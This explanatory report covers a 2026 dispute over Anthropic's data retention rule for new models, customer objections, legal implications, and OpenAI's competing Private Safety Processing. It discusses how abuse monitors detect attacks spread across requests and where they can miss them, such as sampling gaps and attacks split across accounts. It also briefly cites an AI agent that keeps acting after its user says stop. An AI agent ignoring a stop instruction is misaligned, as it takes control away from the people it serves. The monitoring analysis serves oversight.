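Microsoft began limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch, according to *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026). Unnamed sources told Warren that the model was missing from the menu in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. Employees could still use the other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. Microsoft had told staff that its lawyers were evaluating the June rule, and their main concerns were customer data and confidential information. Microsoft did not comment before the story ran on June 10.

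Many outlets repeated the story, but their reports are not independent confirmation. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, for example, relies on a wire report that relies on The Verge, which published the story first. Some retellings also strengthened the claim, and *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) called the restriction a temporary ban. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) stayed closer to the original. The restriction was more like a hold than a refusal, since the legal review was unfinished. It also had little effect on Microsoft's staff at first, because Fable 5 went offline for everyone on June 12.

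Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable 5 to its own customers through Foundry and GitHub Copilot. The two decisions are compatible because each customer could decide whether to accept the storage terms, whereas if Microsoft had used the model itself, it would have handed over its own data and perhaps its customers' data too.

Three more companies came up in September, in The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarized the restrictions on September 14:

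| Company | Reported restriction |
|---|---|
| Palantir, which sells data-analysis software | Asked for an irrevocable guarantee of ZDR before offering Anthropic's models through its software |
| Nvidia, the chipmaker | Limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and government contractor | Barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work |

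These reports also rest on unnamed sources, and neither the three companies nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters. *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that a large US utility canceled a plan to test Fable on core power infrastructure because it could not get an irrevocable guarantee either. This is a secondhand account, credited to The Information, and it does not name the utility.

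Palantir has since confirmed on the record that it still works with Anthropic. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, November 1, 2026) quotes its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying of the relationship, "I don't regret it." The reported dispute did not end the partnership, regardless of what happened to the guarantee.

Some of these companies had commercial reasons to be wary of Anthropic. Nvidia has its own models, and Microsoft, according to Reuters, was using customers' worries to pitch isolated cloud environments and its own AI products. Their objections could still be right, and customers without competing products could make the same ones.

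### A promise that left out the next model

Anthropic can argue that it kept its word. It continued to honor ZDR for older models and offered the new ones on different terms, and no customer had to buy them.

The customers reply that a ZDR agreement loses value every time Anthropic excludes a better model from it. Companies that build software around an AI provider expect to move to its newer models, and providers eventually retire the old ones. A company with ZDR had to choose between a weaker model and weaker privacy, while competitors on ordinary terms could use Fable 5 immediately. It also could not predict when it would face the same choice again.

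Anthropic also published the rule on the day it took effect, so a ZDR customer that wanted Fable 5 at launch had no time for a legal review. Existing systems kept working because the rule applied only to new models.

Palantir reportedly demanded an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention, which makes sense because an ordinary promise would have left Anthropic free to make another exception for a later model. Palantir also builds other companies' models into software it sells, so it would have to explain any change in Anthropic's terms to its own customers.

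However, Anthropic has a good reason to refuse, because it would be giving up the records for future models before it knew how dangerous they were. Giving up the right to change its safeguards would spare customers the risk of new terms, but Anthropic would risk being unable to investigate misuse of a much stronger model. As a compromise, a contract could require, for example, a year's notice of any change, but that would not help if a model turned out to be dangerous at launch.

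### Trade secrets in prompts and code

An engineer who asks Claude to fix a program may have to send it the code that competitors would most like to see. In the subheading of its September story, The Information described rising "paranoia" about whether Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their customers' intellectual property.

Both companies say they do not train on business customers' data by default, but customers cannot check this, and a provider may not be able to confirm it either. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites a dispute in which OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. The dispute explains why some customers wanted more than a promise, though it is not evidence that Anthropic misused anything.

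Customers cannot easily check that Anthropic is keeping its ZDR promise either, but under ZDR a copy of unflagged traffic would exist only if Anthropic broke the agreement or made a mistake. The 30-day rule creates that copy even when everyone behaves properly, and a single later mistake could expose it.

Trade secret law gives companies another reason for care. In both the US and the EU, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing it with a supplier that has agreed to keep it confidential normally doesn't break this rule, and many companies already store their source code with outside hosts. So 30-day retention would not by itself end a company's legal protection. But a company that let employees send secrets to a provider without reading the storage terms would have a weaker case if it later sued someone for stealing them.

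Restoring ZDR would not remove every worry about secrecy, because it covers only the text of prompts and outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also collect metadata about how customers use their services, and that it is hard to find out exactly what this includes. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymizes its usage data. A company worried about what its usage patterns reveal would need separate terms.

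On September 16, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, introduced a technical solution by running its models on hardware that encrypts the computer's memory. Cohere says this prevents both itself and the cloud company from reading a customer's data. Each response comes with a report that lets the customer verify the hardware and software. Customers therefore don't have to rely entirely on the provider's word, but a provider whose staff can't read the data also can't do the kind of human review that Anthropic wanted for flagged conversations.

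### A month of records to steal

Retention also makes a break-in at the provider more damaging. An intruder who could read everything in Anthropic's systems for one day could collect roughly that day's traffic from a customer with ZDR. From a customer under the 30-day rule, the intruder could also take the previous 30 days' traffic, for a total about 31 times as large. If the intruder stayed for a month, the ratio would fall to about two to one, with 60 days of traffic taken from the customer under the 30-day rule and 30 days from the customer with ZDR.

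The records would also be unusually attractive to thieves, because the rule put the recent work of companies that had insisted on ZDR to protect sensitive work into one provider's storage. A thief who wanted merger plans or unreleased source code would otherwise have to break into those companies one at a time.

This objection assumes that someone is likely to break into Anthropic's storage, and customers' own systems may be more vulnerable. The keys in Anthropic's September threat report came from companies that criminals had already broken into. Companies also keep many of the documents they send to Claude on their own servers for years. But the copy Anthropic retains adds to that risk, so even a customer with excellent security ends up more exposed.

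### The work of adding a new data holder

A company that processes other people's data usually tells them which suppliers handle it. A direct customer with ZDR already sent its prompts to Anthropic, so it probably listed Anthropic as a supplier. If it had described Anthropic as processing text without storing it, the June rule meant it had to correct the description before using Fable 5. The change was larger for Bedrock customers, because Amazon's June terms made Anthropic a new recipient of their prompts.

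Suppose a payroll company uses Claude through Bedrock to answer questions from 400 employers. It might have to notify all 400 that Anthropic would now receive employees' data, wait for objections and answer them. If three employers refused, it would have to run two versions of its service or give up on Fable. The law would not forbid the change, but the work could take months, and the company's rivals might already have the model.

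### When 30 days of storage breaks the law

CX Today wrote in September that regulated companies could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This claim is too broad, because the GDPR protects personal data (information about identifiable people), and much proprietary material, such as source code, contains little of it. The regulation also sets no general retention limit shorter than 30 days.

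#### Personal data in the EU

The most relevant GDPR principles are data minimisation and storage limitation, both in Article 5. Data minimisation requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Under storage limitation, an organization may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose, so 30 days of storage can satisfy both.

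However, the organization responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Anthropic has not publicly justified the 30-day period, so a customer has little to show a regulator who asks about it. Sending more personal data than the task needs would be a clearer breach. A company that pastes a complete personnel file into a prompt to correct one paragraph has a problem even under ZDR, and retention makes it worse.

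Article 28 covers suppliers that handle personal data ("processors") on behalf of whoever decides why and how to use it (the "controller"). They need a written contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. A processor also needs the controller's written authorization before it brings in another processor. If that authorization is general, the processor must give notice of changes so that the controller can object. The payroll company would breach this duty if it switched to Fable before telling the employers. If it gave notice and no employer objected, the rule would only have added work.

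Anthropic may be acting as a controller when it searches stored conversations for misuse, even if the contract calls it a processor. It does this partly to protect the public and itself, and the GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller for that processing. Anthropic would then need its own legal basis, and the customer would need one for sharing the data. This would not make retention unlawful, since companies can often justify security monitoring as a legitimate interest.

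#### Privileged legal material

Under US case law, a lawyer can generally use a confidential service provider without ending privilege. Law firms already rely on outside companies for email and document storage. Thirty days of encrypted storage at Anthropic is similar and would probably not end privilege by itself.

Human review is riskier. If an Anthropic employee opens a flagged memo to look for misuse, the employee is not helping the lawyer advise the client, so an opponent in a lawsuit could argue that the disclosure went beyond what the legal work required. The argument might fail, especially if the contract required confidentiality, but a client has good reason to avoid being the test case.

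Lawyers also have a professional duty of confidentiality that is wider than privilege. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to information about a client's case. A firm could meet that standard with 30-day retention if it checked the provider's terms and security, but it could not send the documents of a client who had forbidden outside storage.

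#### Non-public financial information

Information about an unannounced merger can move share prices, so the law limits who may have it. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits disclosing such information except in the normal course of a person's work or duties. It also requires companies that issue securities, and those acting for them, to keep lists of the people working for them who have access to the information. US law requires brokers to maintain written policies designed to prevent the misuse of such information.

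None of these rules bans storage by a supplier. An Anthropic reviewer could be a problem for a bank, which could not name that person on a list in advance and might not know they had read about the deal. Whether the list must include the reviewer depends on the arrangement, and cautious banks would want to know before sending anything. For ordinary customer records, US financial privacy rules mainly require the bank to choose suppliers with suitable security and bind them to it by contract, which adds work but does not prevent the bank from using them.

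#### US health data

Under HIPAA, a hospital may give patient records to a supplier only after the two sign a business associate agreement, which restricts what the supplier may do with the records and requires it to report breaches. These agreements, including Anthropic's, can allow 30 days of storage.

A hospital would break the law if it used a service on patient records that its health-data agreement did not cover. Anthropic's agreement requires zero data retention (ZDR) for Claude Code run with a developer-console key, but customers had to give up ZDR to use Fable 5. If the same terms applied in June, a hospital could not lawfully have used Fable 5 on patient records through Claude Code with such a key. It could have sent the records to Fable 5 through a covered part of the API instead.

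### A law firm with merger documents

Suppose a law firm with offices in New York and Frankfurt wanted to use Fable 5 on client documents in July 2026. It buys Claude directly from Anthropic, has ZDR for its document software and advises 200 clients, some of them on unannounced mergers. It would have had to work through roughly these steps:

1. Find out which tools the rule affects. Lawyers who use the chat interface on Claude Enterprise already have standard retention, according to Anthropic, so nothing changes for them. Only the document software needs a decision.
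2. Read the agreements with clients. Suppose 150 of them only require the firm to protect confidential information, 40 require notice before a new supplier stores documents, and 10 forbid outside storage without written consent. The firm can go ahead with the first group once it has reviewed Anthropic's security. It must send 40 notices, and it must either renegotiate with the last 10 clients or leave their documents out.
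3. Deal with personal data. The firm is normally a controller for its own case files, so it needs an Article 28 contract with Anthropic that covers storage. It should also record why the storage is necessary, and check that its privacy notices disclose this kind of recipient.
4. Decide what to do about live mergers. The firm should ask who at Anthropic could read a flagged document and whether it would find out. If it cannot get access logs or its own encryption key, it has a strong reason to keep live deals away from Fable.
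5. Check any promise to delete documents by a fixed date. Anthropic said at launch that it would delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases," as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* recalls, so a letter that promises a client certain deletion needs an exception. Because ZDR has exceptions too, the letter may have been inaccurate before June.
6. Separate the traffic. The firm can turn on retention in a new workspace and send only approved documents there, while the other clients' documents stay in a ZDR workspace with an Opus model. It should also limit which administrators can accept Anthropic's retention terms.

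Most of this is work the firm would do once for any supplier that stores client files. Only the 10 clients that forbid outside storage, and perhaps the live mergers, would stop the firm from using Fable.

A bank in the EU would also have to amend any contract that did not provide for storage at Anthropic. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies' contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier will store data and to make the supplier give notice before changing the location.

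Since September 1, an eligible firm or bank has been able to use the interim exemption and put off most of these steps.

### Customers who supported the rule

On June 9, Anthropic published endorsements from two security chiefs on the help page announcing the rule. Fermin Serna of Databricks said his company "strongly" supported Anthropic's effort to bring this new class of safeguards to the industry. Matthew Kemmelhar of Stripe argued that using AI for defense becomes more important as it gets better at finding security flaws. He also praised Anthropic for being open about how it handles and retains data.

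These statements are genuine support from people whose job is to protect sensitive data, but they are limited evidence that affected customers accepted the rule. Anthropic chose and published them. Neither man said that his company had given up ZDR or would send its own confidential data to the new models. Serna also mentioned that Anthropic's models help Databricks serve its customers. Anthropic quickly removed the endorsements and gave no reason on the page, but the removal does not prove that either company had changed its mind.

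A better argument for the rule than those in the endorsements is that it can protect the customers themselves. A bank, for example, could be a victim of the attacks Anthropic wants to detect, and it benefits if Anthropic catches someone using another company's stolen key against it. Each customer would like Anthropic to monitor every other customer's traffic while its own stays private. If Anthropic let everyone with a good reason opt out, it could no longer monitor the accounts where a stolen key might do the most damage.

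Anthropic later discussed the problem with more than 100 business customers. It concluded, as quoted in CX Today, that they "generally understood" the value of retention for safety and security, but that many found it hard to use models that required it, especially in regulated industries. This is Anthropic's own summary, and it doesn't include how many customers held each view. It fits the legal position, since a bank can agree that monitoring is useful and still have clients who forbid the storage.

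### Did the rule cost Anthropic sales?

The best public figures on adoption come from Ramp, a payments company that tracks what businesses spend on AI. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) describes Ramp's sample as more than 70,000 US companies that use its corporate cards and bill payment.

In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Fable still ranked third of the ten models listed, just behind Sonnet 4.6. In August, the Financial Times reported a later figure of about 11% for Fable.

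Price is the likelier explanation for most of this. Willison thinks the July breakdown supports the idea that Fable's cost made it less popular. According to *AI商业模式遭冲击*, 赵's Chinese summary of the Financial Times article, analysts and Anthropic investors also blamed the price, as well as older models being good enough for most work. Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July, and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable. The June suspension also hurt, and customers may have hesitated to depend on a model that the government had just taken offline.

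Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, named data retention as another obstacle. Zhao (赵) attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration, apparently confusing Anthropic's rule with the government's export controls, and doesn't estimate how much the rules mattered.

Ramp's data are also poorly suited to measuring the effect. The June rule changed nothing for companies without ZDR, and they probably make up most of the sample. Large banks and law firms, which are more likely to have ZDR, may buy Claude through a cloud contract that doesn't show up as a payment to Anthropic. Anthropic could measure the effect much better from its own records by comparing Fable's share of spending among ZDR customers with its share among similar companies on ordinary terms, before and after September 1.

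Anthropic kept growing despite any lost sales. Its annualized revenue, a month's sales projected over a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and the rule was in force for much of that time. Some investors had hoped for more than $80 billion, but the price, the suspension or the rule could have caused the shortfall in Fable sales.

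## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the June rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow." About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which monitors across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

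OpenAI said its existing checks for ZDR customers, which evaluate each interaction separately, can miss people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or coordinate several accounts. It also gave the example of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Detecting this requires checking both the instruction to stop and the agent's later actions, which may be many requests apart.

### Who can use it and where the records sit

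PSP is for businesses that OpenAI has approved for ZDR. It does not cover people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, whose data settings stayed the same.

OpenAI said customers' content could be stored either on infrastructure the customer controls or in OpenAI's own storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI was still developing the second option in August, and said its staff would have no copy of the keys.

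*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's setup guide by the consultancy Convective, explains how the first option works. PSP makes a record only when a classifier refers an interaction for further checking or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must make sure its own deletion rules don't remove them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy.

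A company using PSP therefore has a partial record of its last 30 days of traffic, whereas Anthropic's June rule created a complete one. In an August post about the pace of its model development, OpenAI wrote that its systems would "discard the data after analysis" and keep only signals about abuse. That is consistent with Convective's account if OpenAI meant its own working copy. But a law firm that has promised a client there will be no record anywhere could not keep that promise under PSP.

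### One case, from the first question to the alert

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that the system should catch, for example, someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Suppose both questions come from the account of a software firm that uses PSP with its own Azure storage. On Monday, a classifier rates the first question as slightly suspicious, but not enough to block it. The model answers, and PSP writes an encrypted record to the firm's storage. On Thursday, the same thing happens with the second question. An automated reviewer then reads both records together and concludes that someone may be planning a break-in.

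OpenAI's staff receive only the alert's category and severity, such as "cyberattack" and "high", while the firm receives the full alert and can look up the two conversations in its own systems. If it finds that a thief has been using its key, it can cancel the key. If the questions came from a specialist it had hired to test its defenses, it can tell OpenAI so.

Such a short alert could reveal very little of a contract, even if the monitor were badly designed. With ten categories and four severity levels, for example, an alert could take only 40 forms, which is about five bits of information.

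But the signal's brevity also makes it hard for OpenAI to recognize a false alarm. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, and its staff cannot open the conversation first. The customer can appeal and choose to give OpenAI relevant information. If the flagged conversation is a privileged legal memo, the customer may have to either show OpenAI some of it or find another way to prove its innocence.

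Houze's example also depends on PSP having recorded both questions. If the classifier had found the first one completely ordinary, PSP could have recorded it only through sampling. OpenAI's documentation confirms that it uses sampling in one version of PSP but gives no rate. If PSP sampled 5% of requests at random, the chance of sampling both questions would be 1 in 400. An attacker who sent 40 such requests would leave two records on average and have about a 60% chance of leaving at least two.

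A good classifier matters much more than the sampling rate because it can pick out the requests worth keeping. In Isak and Dressman's tests, a detector that kept only each user's 20 most suspicious messages still caught most attacks, so a partial record can be enough. Those tests don't show how well PSP performs, and OpenAI gave no detection or false alarm rates in its announcement.

An attacker with stolen keys from two companies would be harder to catch. The first question might be in one company's storage and the second in another's, under different encryption keys. In August, OpenAI named coordination across accounts as a risk, but its announcement did not explain how PSP would connect different customers' records. PSP could compare alerts or index entries, though these would contain less evidence than the conversations.

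### How software can read what staff cannot

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes between keeping data from a company's employees and keeping it from the company's systems. Software that OpenAI wrote has to unlock and read a conversation to scan it, wherever the text is stored. PSP's privacy therefore depends on how that software is controlled.

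Encryption keys are one way to control access to records. In a common design, the system encrypts each record with its own key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in a key management service. To open a record, a program sends the service a request to decrypt the record's key. The service checks whether the customer has authorized that program and logs the request. The customer can authorize the monitoring program without authorizing any OpenAI employee, and can later revoke the program's authorization.

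Convective writes that when a PSP customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. A customer that leaves the setting off should find out whether OpenAI's key alone could decrypt its records.

Keys alone do not fully protect the text, because anyone who can change an authorized program might be able to make it copy the text out. Confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware like Cohere's, is meant to prevent this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying exactly which code is running, and an outsider can compare it with published code. In safety monitoring, a customer could use attestation to release its key only to a program that it or an auditor had inspected.

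Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk abstract, that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. He presents these as general methods and does not describe Private Safety Processing. He also lists software updates among the difficulties. Each update changes the code, so someone has to inspect the new version or take OpenAI's word for it.

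Recent failures at smaller AI providers show how the hardware can fall short. Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware, suffered a breach of a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another such provider, an attacker ran malicious code in early November. NEAR had set no password on an administrative route in its model-serving software, and a second bug let the attacker reach it. Miller also describes a flaw in the encryption used by a third provider, Venice, that four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed.

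These companies were protecting prompts while a model answered them, so the incidents are not evidence of a flaw in PSP. But they show why the usefulness of an attestation depends on how well the program has been inspected. An attestation can prove that a particular program is running, even if that program has a vulnerability.

### The white paper and the rollout

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September and had published one by November. Miller links to the paper, and OpenAI's documentation refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for more on one of the storage options.

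OpenAI began rolling out the feature in phases on September 22, according to Convective. By November 23, OpenAI's documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among its data controls and no longer described it as a preview. In addition to ZDR approval, customers must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

PSP is separate from Private Inference, which OpenAI began piloting with a small group of customers in late November. Private Inference keeps prompts and responses encrypted on isolated hardware while the model processes them, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). PSP covers what happens to records used for safety checks. A company could reasonably want both, because storing records safely does not protect a prompt during processing.

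### What OpenAI conceded and what it disputed

OpenAI conceded Anthropic's main technical point, that checking each interaction separately is not enough, and designed PSP around the monitor's need for stored material. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, likewise says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it remembers something.

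The companies disagreed about who needs access to the records. Anthropic had called its retention rule "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, and the rule let Anthropic's reviewers open flagged conversations. OpenAI argued that software could detect attacks and leave the investigation to the customer. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic moved toward the customer-held model when it announced EFS less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview.

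OpenAI's position is plausible for detection, since automated systems already did most of that work at both companies. It is weaker for investigation. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign using its own records. Under PSP, OpenAI would need the affected customers to share theirs. A company whose key had been stolen would probably agree, but one responsible for the misuse would have good reason to refuse.

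Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verification. He also notes that it leaves customers to investigate incidents themselves. A large bank may already have a team for that, but a small software company may have nobody who can tell whether a high-severity alert is a real attack. The records needed to find out expire after 30 days.

Storing records with customers also raises the question of who could obtain them in a lawsuit. In 2025, the court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because the company held none of their data. Under PSP, OpenAI does not hold the records either, but a court could order a customer to produce them in a lawsuit involving that customer. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither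 OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by a customer.

### When OpenAI can withdraw zero retention

OpenAI presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR, but in its November documentation it reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after notifying them in writing. It has two replacement arrangements for those customers.

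| Arrangement | Customer content kept for safety monitoring | Review by OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Referred or sampled interactions, in the customer's storage | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private Retention with PSP | Flagged content and a sample of requests, in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, with OpenAI | Allowed |

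All three have an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

OpenAI says it will impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It states no such condition for Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off". OpenAI also does not specify in its documentation who holds the encryption keys for Private Retention, although it said in August that customers would control the keys to content on its servers. A customer moved to this arrangement should settle in its contract who holds the keys and how much notice it will get, since OpenAI promises notice "in advance" but gives no minimum period.

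These clauses are narrower than Anthropic's June rule, which applied to every ZDR customer that wanted the new models. Safety Retention does not cover unflagged traffic. But OpenAI's standard terms also lack the kind of irrevocable guarantee that Palantir reportedly wanted from Anthropic.

For API customers without special terms, OpenAI's practice is close to Anthropic's. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. A business can ask for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which generally leaves prompts and responses out of these logs but still lets the business use features that store data for other reasons.

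## The September announcement: what Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic defended the June rule in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its own models pose, published on August 14, eighteen days before it announced a replacement for the rule. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the report mainly as news of an unreleased model, but Axios highlighted the passage on data storage. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to put its business at risk, but believed it was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests."

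Anthropic may have written the passage some weeks earlier. It described the rule as "recently announced", although the rule was nine weeks old. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report covers events only up to July 15. He also found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its core threat models. The report in which Anthropic called retention essential against cyberattacks thus mostly assesses other dangers, such as misaligned models and biological weapons.

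The passage also doesn't specify who has to hold the data, so Anthropic could move the records to its customers' storage without contradicting its claim that retention is essential.

### From the leak to the announcement

OpenAI previewed PSP on August 19. The next day, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud. *Anthropic修改AI数据保留政策 企业获自主控制权* (2026), a similar summary on the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that Anthropic had been preparing the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. iTnews' *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy* also reported that businesses would still have to retain data for 30 days. The early reports thus described a change in where the data would be stored, which offered little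 to customers who wanted no data retained.

Anthropic made the plan official on September 1, the day after it placed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under the 30-day rule. It promised to introduce EFS in phases starting later in the fall, on its own platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic also denied that it had introduced the June rule to get training data.

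### The terms of the interim exemption

Anthropic describes the exemption on its *Covered Models* page, which by December also included Fable 5.2. The exemption has never covered a Mythos model, so the approved partners who use Mythos must still accept retention.

Anthropic decides which organizations are eligible, and either it or their cloud provider contacts them. Others can fill in a form to ask for consideration. The page gives no test that a company could apply to itself, and describes EFS only as being for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. A hospital or a bank would seem to fit, but neither can be sure of acceptance. On the request form for the permanent system, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic warns that completing it does not guarantee access.

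An eligible customer may use the exemption only for its "own internal business applications." A bank whose staff use Fable to summarize loan files would qualify. The payroll company in the earlier example probably would not, because it uses Claude to serve other companies. Some products built on Claude can offer the exemption to their eligible business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic says it is working to extend this to more products.

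The exemption is also temporary, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, "including in response to misuse." The page has no end date or promised notice period. In September, Anthropic said the exemption would last "until EFS is ready", but it did not define "ready". The exemption was still on the page in early December, after the EFS beta had opened. A company that builds a system around the exemption should plan for a move to EFS or another model.

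The exemption is revocable and by default does not cover software sold to others. These terms would have done little to reassure Palantir, which had reportedly wanted an irrevocable guarantee.

The exemption changes only how data is stored and reviewed. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, its classifiers still check each request in real time, and it can still suspend an account. A bank's security tester whose request to Fable triggers a classifier gets the same response as before.

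### What stayed in place

The 30-day rule now covers six models by default, up from two in June. Anthropic added the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more than two months after it announced EFS.

A ZDR customer therefore still cannot use Fable unless it accepts retention, obtains the exemption or sets up EFS.

The *Covered Models* page makes this needlessly hard to work out. Anthropic writes near the top that ZDR "is not available" wherever customers can access Covered Models, and describes the exemption only at the end. A compliance officer who stopped at the first statement would conclude that the bank could not use Fable under ZDR at all. In early December the page still described EFS as a future product, although PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) had reported the opening of the beta on November 24.

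The effect of the September announcement depended on the customer:

| Customer | Terms for the model in August | Terms for the model after September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms, using Fable | 30-day retention | No change |
| ZDR customer with the exemption, using Fable internally | 30-day retention | ZDR, temporarily |
| ZDR customer selling a product built on Fable | 30-day retention | 30-day retention, unless Anthropic agrees to other terms |
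| ZDR customer without the exemption, using Fable | 30-day retention | 30-day retention until it can move to EFS |
| Approved partner using Mythos | 30-day retention | No exemption |

### "Drops", "reverses" or "softens"?

The CX Today headline of September 2 said that Anthropic had dropped the requirement "for Mythos and Fable 5.1," but it still applied to Mythos, and only customers with the exemption were free of it on Fable 5.1. The article itself was more careful, describing Anthropic as "backing away" from the requirement and saying EFS would "eventually" provide the privacy of ZDR. Its subheading said Anthropic was following OpenAI's "adoption" of ZDR, but OpenAI had offered ZDR before August and was promising to continue.

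The September announcement only partly restored the situation before June 9, when a company with ZDR could use Anthropic's best generally available model without any stored copy. The exemption restores it for some customers and for a limited time. EFS, the permanent replacement, creates a copy in the customer's cloud. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) has a joking subheading that the data has "just moved rooms", which is closer to the truth than "reverses".

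"Softens" is the best of the three words. Bonifacic used it in November, when the beta opened, and the DeepLearning.AI article used it shortly after the announcement, adding that the 30-day requirement would stay. Even "softens" understates the change for a bank with the exemption, because the bank went from having to store everything to storing nothing. The more neutral "revises", in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, is also accurate but doesn't show which way the policy moved.

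### How customers shaped the replacement

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care, law, telecommunications and retail. It says it worked with leaders at companies including Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue, and every US global systemically important bank. Regulators believe these banks are so large and interconnected that the failure of one could endanger the world's financial system.

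The banks also worked through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight ARC members spent months on the question with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security. ARC's head, Scott DePasquale, said they defined who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data. Regulators also count eight US banks as globally systemically important. These may be the same eight institutions, but Anthropic does not say so.

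The customers objected to different parts of the June rule for different reasons, and Anthropic built EFS around their feedback. They already monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help monitoring AI agents, but they worried about whether Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulatory standards. They also did not want the work of adding another company that held their data. Many told Anthropic that a person should check the flags, but that the person had to be one of their own employees.

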